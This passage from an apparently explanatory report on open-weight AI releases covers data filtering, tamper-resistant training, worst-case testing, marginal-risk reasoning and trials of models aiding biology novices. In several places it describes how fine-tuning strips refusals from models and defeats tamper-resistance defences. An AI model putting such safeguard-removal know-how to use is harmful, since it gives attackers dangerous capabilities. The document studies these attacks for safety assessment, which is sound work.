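For the largest models, removing documents led to a slowdown of about 30-fold, and removing tokens led to one of over 7,000-fold. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. An adversary then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical articles to bring a model of about 1 billion parameters level with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This was a twentyfold increase, up from threefold in their smallest model.

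That is a large relative gain from a low base. Two million tokens is about a ten-thousandth of the model's pre-training data. Filtering alone also looks much weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because learning to predict the wording of medical articles is easier than learning to answer expert questions.

Another approach is to confine the unwanted knowledge to particular weights during training and delete those weights before release. In small experiments, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that this removed knowledge of biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering the training data caused. It also worked better than filtering when the filter had missed some unwanted documents.

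The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering training data seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model doesn't need special facts to be abusive or to attempt a harmful request. Hacking is an awkward case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question.

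The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left some viral genomes out of its training data, but researchers have shown that further training can improve some of its risky capabilities. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filtering, so it is hard to judge how much protection it gave.

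### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering has to happen before pre-training, which is expensive to repeat. Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect a model that already exists. The developer typically simulates an attack and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses harmful requests afterwards. Some methods are instead designed to make the model lose its general abilities if anyone retrains it to be harmful.

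Developers of these methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred training steps. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of attack and found current defences of this type "largely unsuccessful".

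Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen defences and tested six on four models. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end of the attack than at release. One defence still kept harmfulness low on one model, and in some runs the attack also damaged the model's general abilities, which would make it less useful to a criminal. Zloczower and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is that the developer has to choose a defence before release, while the attacker decides afterwards how much effort to spend on breaking it.

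A newer method, PATCHER, trains the model against longer simulated attacks than were practical with earlier methods. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that, compared with the next best method, PATCHER cut the success rate of attacks by 53–68% on the most favourable of three sets of attack data and by 6–38% on the least favourable. Across all the combinations tested on the paper's main model, which has only 1.5 billion parameters, the model complied with 16–71% of harmful requests after an attack when trained with PATCHER, and 25–76% with ordinary safety training. This is progress, but a developer could not rely on it to prevent attackers from gaining a dangerous capability.

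### Measuring the worst case before release

If a developer can't count on its safeguards, it can at least test what the model would do without them. In worst-case testing, the developer removes the refusals and tries to make the model as dangerous as possible, as an adversary would, then measures the result before deciding whether to publish.

OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical experts, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They made a version of gpt-oss-120b that refused almost no requests, and trained further versions to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot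 AI and Alibaba.

The extra training helped substantially in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1. The extra training made little difference in hacking, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 overall. On simulated networks, none of the models succeeded without hints.

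Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

The study probably exaggerates gpt-oss's advantage over other open models, because only gpt-oss received the extra training. It may also understate what an attacker could achieve, because it used small training sets and simple tools and did not try training on the documents that had been filtered out. OpenAI was also evaluating its own model. Even a perfect test would go out of date, since the weights stay public while training methods and tools improve.

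One comparison in the study shows that halving some of the biology data in pre-training had little effect. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similarly capable closed model that had the full amount. This is only weak evidence against the much stronger filtering used by O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove all of the relevant documents.

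Few developers have published tests like OpenAI's. Casper and colleagues knew of no other for a leading open-weight model when their paper appeared in March 2026. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* later reported a similar test of Inkling and Inkling-Small, two models the company released in July. The company trained versions of both to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks beyond what existing open models already give. Four outside organisations also tested the models for various risks. The fine-tuning test was narrower than OpenAI's, because the company describes removing refusals but not training the models to be better at dangerous tasks. The company also gives conclusions without scores, so outsiders can't check how close the comparison was.

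Z.ai has endorsed worst-case testing in principle. The framework by Tse and colleagues, which the social enterprise Concordia AI developed with Z.ai, says developers should treat worst-case tests as a necessary step before an open release. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

### Protection, duration and cost

| Method | What it protects against | How long it lasts | Cost to legitimate users |
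|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, monitoring and bans | Misuse through the developer's service | Until someone uses a downloaded copy | Less privacy, some blocked requests |
| Refusal training | Casual misuse | Until someone alters the model or finds an altered copy | Some refused requests |
| Tamper-resistant training | Cheap attempts to alter the model | Several hundred steps at best in outside tests, and often only dozens | Sometimes weaker knowledge and fluency |
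| Filtering training data | Use of knowledge the model would otherwise have | Up to 10,000 steps in one study, but the user can supply the missing material | Less expert help in the filtered field |
| Worst-case testing | An uninformed decision to release | Until attackers have better methods than the testers had | None, unless the release is delayed |

Filtering training data gives an open model the most lasting protection. It is best suited to biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge comes from identifiable documents, and much less suited to fraud or harassment, which require little specialist knowledge. Developers can combine it with the other methods. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering and circuit breaking together resisted several attacks better than either did alone.

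Filtering mainly burdens scientists who need the missing knowledge for legitimate work. With a closed model, the developer could give only trusted researchers access to a database of the removed material. With an open model, researchers can reduce the burden by putting the papers they need into the prompt, but an attacker who has the same papers can do this too.

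## How should the added risk of an open release be judged?

Even with the best current safeguards, an open-weight model can give some help to a person who wants to misuse it. So can a search engine, a textbook or an older model. Before deciding whether a release is acceptable, a developer or a government therefore needs to know how much harm it would add to what people can already do. Researchers call this the marginal risk:

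marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

The added risk of an open release is hard to judge because it depends on what the model is compared with. A model that looks dangerous next to a search engine may look harmless next to the models people can already download.

### Six steps

Most discussions of marginal risk start from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper adapts its method from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. An analyst goes through six steps for one kind of misuse at a time.

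The table applies the steps to spear phishing, in which a criminal sends emails tailored to each victim. The last column gives Kapoor and colleagues' assessment of a 2023 study in which Hazell argued that language models let criminals run such campaigns on a larger scale.

| Step | In the case of phishing | Did Hazell's study cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Low-skilled criminals plan the fraud and have a model write the emails | Yes |
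| 2. Describe the existing risk | How much harm phishing does without open models | Partly, with examples of successful scams |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | How well email services and operating systems block such messages | No |
| 4. Find evidence of added risk | Whether open models help criminals get past those defences | No |
| 5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk | Whether new tools, including AI ones, could stop the extra emails | Partly |
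| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Whether emails were already cheap to write, and whether current defences will fail | No |

The fourth step matters most. A model may write a flawless phishing email and still add nothing to the risk, because a filter blocks the message or because criminals could already write good emails cheaply. A convincing study would send phishing emails written by people, a closed model and an open model through the same filters, then compare how many recipients fell for each.

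### What earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues assessed one study for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in all but the study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material. In a study of disinformation, for example, Musser showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but did not consider the cost of distributing it through accounts that a social network won't shut down. Kapoor and colleagues think that cost is probably larger.

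They suggest the debate has been so heated partly because researchers who seemed to disagree about a risk had often analysed different steps and made different assumptions about the others.

This result supports only limited conclusions. An incomplete study can't show by itself whether open models have increased a risk. Seven studies are also a small sample, and Kapoor and colleagues did not require them to compare open models with anything else. Several of Kapoor's co-authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

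The method also doesn't settle what to do when the evidence is missing. Someone who wants proof of added risk before restricting a release will publish in most such cases, while someone who wants proof of safety will wait. Since nobody can recall the weights once they are published, a mistaken release is harder to correct than a mistaken delay. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not a complete guide to release decisions. It does not weigh risks against benefits, and it leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

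They worked through two cases themselves, and judged the marginal risk of open models considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent but low for automated searches for flaws in software. Attackers already had tools for finding flaws, defenders could use the models too, and closed models offered little extra protection. When they showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 a piece of code with a recently discovered flaw, both spotted it. A company that hosts a model can't easily tell whether the person asking wants to fix the flaw or exploit it.

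The second verdict depended on three stated assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them to update their security practices, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. All three were reasonable in February 2024. By 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The GLM-5.3 result is a good reason to repeat the analysis, even though building an attack is a different task from finding a flaw.

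### The rising baseline

The most serious objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each publish a model that adds 5% to some risk, and that everyone considers 5% acceptable. If the risk starts at R, after ten releases it is

R × 1.05^10 ≈ 1.63 × R

The total has risen by 63%, although nobody approved an increase of more than 5%.

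Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also warn that increases that each look acceptable can compound into a substantial rise in total risk. The report's previous edition (2025) recommends deciding how much total risk is tolerable before measuring any additions. If the limit in the example were 50% above the starting level, the first eight releases would pass and the ninth would fail. The ninth developer could fairly complain that its model adds the same 5% as the others. A fixed limit controls the total, but somebody still has to decide which developers may add to it.

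The size of the original risk also matters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks. Ten small increases in a minor kind of fraud may be tolerable even when one small increase in the risk of a pandemic is not.

Companies have already written rising baselines into their policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allowed it to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change,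 keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and make sure that the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully. Even with these conditions, one poorly protected open model could lead to weaker safeguards on closed models. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had more passenger deaths.

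### How defenders of the method can reply

One reply is that the objection does not apply to the original version of the method. In the second and third steps, Kapoor and colleagues describe the risk and the defences as they would be without any open models, so earlier open releases do not raise that baseline. But Kapoor and colleagues also allow comparisons with "other relevant reference points". Later writers, including Bengio and colleagues, define marginal risk relative to existing models in general, and the objection does apply to that definition.

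Another reply is that the increases in risk may not add up. If a criminal uses only the best model available, a second model of the same ability gives them nothing new, so ten equivalent releases might raise the risk by 5% in total. According to Williams and colleagues, this requires that criminals know about the more dangerous model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. The researchers doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can be more useful in combination. The reply fails more clearly for accidents, such as bad medical advice, because the harm grows with the number of people using unsafe models.

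Defences also improve. Kapoor and colleagues include this in their fifth step, and the 2025 report agrees that better defences could keep marginal risk low while models become more capable. If improvements cut the risk by 5% after each release in the example, the total after ten releases is

R × (1.05 × 0.95)^10 ≈ 0.98 × R

which is slightly lower than at the start. This is a good answer where defenders can keep pace, as email filters might. It is no answer where a defence takes years to build and a new open model arrives every few months.

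The strongest practical argument for using marginal risk is that people can often measure it. Williams and colleagues criticize using competitors as the baseline, but they still call marginal risk "a sensible approach" in general, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their absolute probability well. A developer also controls only its own release. If nine models have already been released, withholding a tenth prevents only the risk that the tenth would add.

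That last point is correct, but it does not fully excuse the developer. Williams and colleagues compare the developer to the owner of one of five asbestos mines where a worker has spent time, when exposure in any two would be enough to cause cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure in their mine, yet some courts would hold all five owners liable.

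Developers and governments need different baselines, because a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it would change now, while a government needs to know how far the total risk has moved since a fixed date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares a baseline limited to the technology of, say, 2023 with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently specify which they use, and recommends that they do. If they reported risk against both baselines, a steady rise in the total would be much easier to notice.

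### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can reverse the judgment of how much risk a model adds. For example, the British and American AI institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack, and the results support very different conclusions depending on the baseline.

| Comparison | Evidence | What K3 appears to add |
|---|---|---|
| A person with only the internet | The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours | A lot, for anyone who isn't an expert |
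| GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model before it | K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 | Some |
| The best closed models, with some safeguards off | They reached step 28.5 on average | Nothing |
| The best closed models, as the public gets them | Depends on how often the safeguards stop an attacker | Anything from very little to a lot |

The internet is the right comparison for measuring what language models as a whole have changed. The best existing open model is the right comparison for measuring what a developer's own release would change, provided that attackers can get and run that model. Comparing the release with closed models whose safeguards are off shows whether it advances the frontier, but is weak evidence of what the public can already do.

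The comparison in the last row is often the most relevant, and it depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the weaker of the two best closed models did so in six of ten. In a hypothetical example, 100 criminals each try a closed model once, and those stopped by its safeguards then try K3, the only open model available.

| Criminals stopped by the closed model's safeguards | Successful attacks without K3 | Extra attacks with K3 | Total |
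|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| 90 of 100 | 6 | 9 | 15 |

K3 increases the number of successful attacks by a sixth when closed models have weak safeguards, and more than doubles it when they have strong ones, because more criminals then need an alternative. An open release adds more risk when closed models are well protected, even though total risk is lower. Ten attempts per model are too few for a forecast, but the example supports Kapoor and colleagues' advice to examine a closed model's safeguards instead of assuming that they work.

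Developers may also count models that don't exist yet. If a competitor will probably publish something similar in three months, they may argue that a release now adds only three months of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that this reasoning can lead each company to behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to. The argument is stronger when the competing model is already public and outsiders have tested it.

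### A lower threshold for open models

In their 2026 framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse and colleagues propose judging a release more broadly, by considering four dimensions together.

| Dimension | What it covers | How publishing the weights affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, and under what rules and oversight | Conditions vary widely, and the developer can't control them |
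| Threat source | The people, errors and faults that could cause harm | More people can get the model and modify it |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do without additional safeguards | The relevant level is the most that a skilled, well-funded team could get out of it |
| Societal resilience | How well a society can withstand the harm and recover | Defenders can also adapt the model and run it themselves |

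In their account, a release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what the fourth can absorb. Whether a model is acceptable could therefore depend on a society's defences. This is sensible but hard to apply to a downloadable model, because societies with weak defences can get it too.

Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a closed one. Suppose two models get the same score on a test of hacking. The closed model's developer reduces some of the risk by controlling access, while the open model's developer gives up that control. Anyone can get the open model, including teams with resources like the developer's own, and those teams can give everyone else copies without safeguards.

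The argument is convincing, but Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the threshold should be. They recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension, so two careful reviewers could reach different verdicts on the same model. The size of the reduction should depend on how the developer measured capability. If the developer ran worst-case tests with the model's refusals removed, the model's score already reflects part of the danger of openness, and a large reduction in the threshold would count that part twice. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds might rise if outside researchers prove good at finding threats in open models.

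The assessment places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights with ordinary documentation and tracks their effects as far as it can. In the yellow zone, it releases the model in stages or only to approved users. In the red zone, it suspends the release. The assessment has to cover versions that other people might make from the model, including ones with the safeguards removed.

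The framework's baseline also rises as the closed frontier advances. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed that frontier, and only light measures for those well below it. A developer that always stayed a year behind could qualify for light measures every time, while its models became steadily more dangerous. To guard partly against this, they adopt fixed "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and tell developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities calls for a different threshold.

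Z.ai releases open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in rules that allow such releases. That makes its support for a stricter threshold more credible, since the threshold would apply to its own products. The framework presents the staged release of GLM-5.3 as good practice but doesn't say which zone the model fell into or what result would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private.

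## Do language models help people make biological weapons?

One of the earliest arguments about publishing model weights concerned pandemics. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people at a hackathon to pose as terrorists and find out how to obtain a historical pandemic virus. The participants used the ordinary version of Meta's Llama 2 and one fine-tuned to answer anything. They ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in biology, had one to three hours, and could also search the web.

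The ordinary version almost always refused to help, but the altered version nearly always tried to. The fine-tuning that removed its refusals cost only about $200. Nobody put together a complete plan, though one person came close. Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would enable many more people to obtain pandemic agents, no matter how well developers had safeguarded the models. They proposed making developers liable for the damage.

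The hackathon is good evidence that people can remove a model's refusals once its weights are published, but it is much weaker evidence that Llama 2 helped anyone, because no group worked with the internet alone. Gopal and colleagues acknowledge that published material is enough to map out several routes to the virus, so the participants might have learned as much from a search engine. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism of a slightly earlier study, in which small groups of students used chatbots to plan an attack. Gopal and colleagues meant their experiment as a preview of future models rather than a measurement of Llama 2, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of the danger would come from the model.

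### Comparing models with the internet

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Two studies in early 2024 tried to measure it by adding the missing comparison with people who had only those other resources.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran the first of these studies at RAND and reported it in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They divided 45 people into teams of three and asked each team to plan an attack in one of four scenarios. All the teams had the internet, and some also had one of two chatbots. The plans of the teams with chatbots did not score significantly higher. RAND announced that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack. Walsh (2024) thought this might be an overstatement because the study had tested only planning. The study also had only 15 teams, too few to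 detect anything but a large difference.

OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students for *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which found that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. On a ten-point scale, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher.

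Peppin and colleagues based the sceptical case partly on these results. They argued that an attacker needs more than information. Somebody with a good plan still has to get materials and equipment, do difficult laboratory work, and release the result successfully, and no study had measured whether better information made those later stages more likely to succeed. They were also sceptical of specialised biological models, because predictions from tools such as AlphaFold often work less well in practice than laboratory measurements. They did not rule out danger from future models. Several of them worked for Cohere and Mistral, which publish open-weight models, so they had some interest in the conclusion, but their point about the later stages was correct.

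Both sides of this dispute cite an estimate that about 30,000 people have the skills to assemble a virus. Gopal and colleagues think it shows how accessible the technology has become, and worry that models will add to the number. Peppin and colleagues think it shows how few people could use the information. Which side is right depends on whether a model can teach people laboratory skills.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

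In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site tested this directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

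Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The five tasks all used low-risk materials. Three were the core tasks, because building a virus from scratch would require all three skills. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task as percentages, which convert to the following numbers of people.

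| Task | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Growing cells (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
| Handling tiny volumes of liquid | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |

Hong and colleagues specified their main outcome in advance as the number of people who completed all three core tasks. One fewer person did so in the group with models than in the other group. Two more successes in the group with models would have reversed the order, so the difference is almost no evidence about whether models help or hinder.

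The counts limit how large the effect could be. By a standard calculation, four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 13%, and five among 76 with a rate from about 2% to 15%. Models could therefore have doubled a novice's chances, say from 4% to 8%, without the trial detecting it. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

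The trial does rule out the effect that many experts expected. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a strong record in forecasting for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with models. At that rate, the group with models would have had about 21 successes, but it had four. The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%.

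Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 novices in 100 would succeed with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 14 would succeed with AI, but anything from 7 to 26 is plausible. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is less reliable than the main comparison.

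Other results also point to a modest benefit. Participants with models were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Small gains like these can add up in a long project. If a model made each of three stages 1.2 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of

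1.2³ ≈ 1.7

The trial was in some ways easier than real weapons work, because participants got the equipment and materials for free and never had to combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in others, because they could not ask anyone for help and had only eight weeks. The 5% and 7% are therefore useful mainly as a baseline for repeating the trial with newer models, not as estimates of how many novices could make a weapon.

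After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected the group with models to have a success rate of 7% if the trial were repeated with 2026 models. If that group had a rate of 25% instead, and the group with only the internet had 5%, they would raise their estimate of the risk to 0.7%.

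### A fourfold gain at the computer

Models helped novices much more on tasks that required no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices eight sets of problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without models. Another 47, from science and engineering, typically did one programming task each, either with or without models. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which the laboratory trial also used.

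Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate. That figure is a ratio of odds, where

odds = chance of being right / chance of being wrong

Accuracy itself rose by a factor of roughly three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%. That is a large improvement, but novices with models were still wrong most of the time.

The experts were often wrong too. On a test of solving practical problems in virology, experts without models scored 22%, while novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. This doesn't mean the novices had become experts, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and much of the skill seems to have come from the models. On most tests, the best model did better by itself than novices did with its help.

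Models gave no advantage in one of the eight sets, a long virology problem on which novices scored 58% without them and 53% with them. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less certain. All the participants had received the key scientific paper for that problem, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the hard part, finding the right source. If their explanation is right, models help novices partly by being very good at finding sources, and they help less once a novice has the right document.

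### Why the two trials disagree

Both trials used models from mid-2025, so better AI can't explain the difference. One likely reason is that some laboratory skills are hard to learn from text, such as recognising healthy cells by sight and keeping samples free of contamination. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Novices also find it hard to tell when a model is wrong. Experts usually write the questions in biology benchmarks, using technical language and including the details a model needs. A beginner may leave out those details or not know what to ask next. In the DNA task, models often recommended the wrong materials, and people who used models requested the right materials about as often as people who didn't. A mistake that would lose one mark on a test can spoil days of laboratory work. Participants in Zhang and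 colleagues' study were also overconfident. When those with models said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time.

Another explanation is that participants didn't use the models well. In the laboratory trial, 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem. Training participants better might therefore have produced a larger effect. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have been enough.

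Automation could make some of these skills less important. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three kinds of computer-based biology task, and every agent outperformed the median expert on all three. In follow-up experiments, programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high controlled a liquid-handling robot. In *LabApprentice* (2026), the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for laboratory robots and instruments, but researchers still designed the experiments and worked at the bench. A novice would need access to such equipment and enough knowledge to set it up, so for now automation probably helps trained scientists more.

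### Help for experts

Some people think the laboratory trial measured the wrong group. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that experts will benefit from a better model before novices do, because they know what to ask and can spot mistakes. By the time novices can complete the tasks, models may have been helping dangerous experts for years. The post points out that past attackers often had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

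A commenter replied that there are far more novices. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder if they could. Among 300 million Americans that is 300 people, but among 200,000 with biology PhDs it is only 0.2. On these numbers, novices as a group would be as dangerous as experts if each had just 1/1,500 of an expert's chance of success:

300 × (1/1,500) = 0.2

The calculation is useful, but it assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to cause such harm, and it ignores people between novices and experts, such as biology graduates who lack one or two specific skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with some university training may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions. OpenAI's 2024 results fit this, though neither group's gain was statistically significant.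 In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much models helped with growing cells, but all the participants were close to beginners.

The best evidence about experts comes from a newer model, Mythos Preview. In 2026 Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to write a detailed plan for a virology task. Those with the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. No one produced a complete plan. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, the plans written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Since Opus 4.5 did better than Opus 4.6, differences of about one error may be due to chance.

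This result is considerably stronger than those of earlier planning studies, and is a reason not to rely on the null results of 2024. But it comes from a test of written work, and Zhang and colleagues' results show that gains on paper can be much larger than gains in the laboratory. In a separate trial of catastrophic scenarios, Anthropic's assessors did not judge any plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

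*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues, contrary to Peppin and colleagues, that existing models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The laboratory trial makes this less convincing for typical beginners, who struggled with simpler tasks even when given the materials. It doesn't establish whether models could guide a determined person with some training.

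Testing experts in a laboratory is possible but harder, because they differ so much that two randomly chosen groups might not be comparable unless they were large. The forum post proposes having each expert do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, and comparing that expert's two results.

### What follows for open models

Active Site's trial used only closed models, but they ran without their usual safety filters. Downloaded models usually run without such filters too, so the results are a reasonable guide to open models of similar ability.

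Open models reached that level some time ago. OpenAI's retrained version of gpt-oss-120b did about as well as o3 on a set of biology tests, and o3 was one of the models in both 2026 trials of novices. By mid-2026 CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was newer than any model in either trial. So anyone who can run a good open model can probably now get the large gains on computer-based tasks and the small, uncertain gains in the laboratory, unless the model's developers filtered the relevant biology out of its training data.

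An attacker might also get more out of an open model by fine-tuning it for biology, but the evidence is mixed. Gopal and colleagues spent about $20 training the altered Llama 2 on virology papers, and it did not noticeably improve. OpenAI's much more ambitious training of gpt-oss did help. The forum post recommends that future trials use fine-tuned open models and set a fixed limit on the imagined attacker's computing power, data and expertise. Without such a limit, the result would depend too much on how much effort the researchers put into fine-tuning.

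How much an open model adds also depends on what the same person can get from closed models. In mid-2025, 89.6% of the participants with models in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of trouble with safeguards, so an open model of equal ability would have added little for them. Anthropic has since put more restrictions on its best models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that models at the level of Mythos Preview know enough biology to be misused to make dangerous weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version says that the public form of the model, Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards that block some biology tasks. If these safeguards work, an open model that matched Mythos Preview in biology would give the public something it can't easily get now.

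It is not clear how close open models are to that point, because the comparisons of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview were about hacking, and UK AISI and CAISI also focused on hacking when they assessed Kimi K3.

Laboratory trials are also too slow to keep up with model releases. A researcher who worked on the Active Site trial writes in a post for METR that it took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that companies launched four new frontier models in that time. The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model. If a trial found that a closed model was more dangerous than expected, its developer could still strengthen the safeguards. The researcher adds that this plan does not work for irreversible releases. A trial of an open-weight model would have to come before publication to affect the decision to release it.

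## What harm have language models done in hacking, fraud and sexual abuse imagery?

People have already used AI against real victims in hacking, fraud and sexual abuse imagery, whereas the evidence on biological weapons comes mainly from experiments. Most recorded cases of AI-assisted hacking and fraud involve closed models or hosted services, while offenders who make sexual abuse imagery seem to rely mainly on open models.

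### An agent that failed and a hacker who didn't

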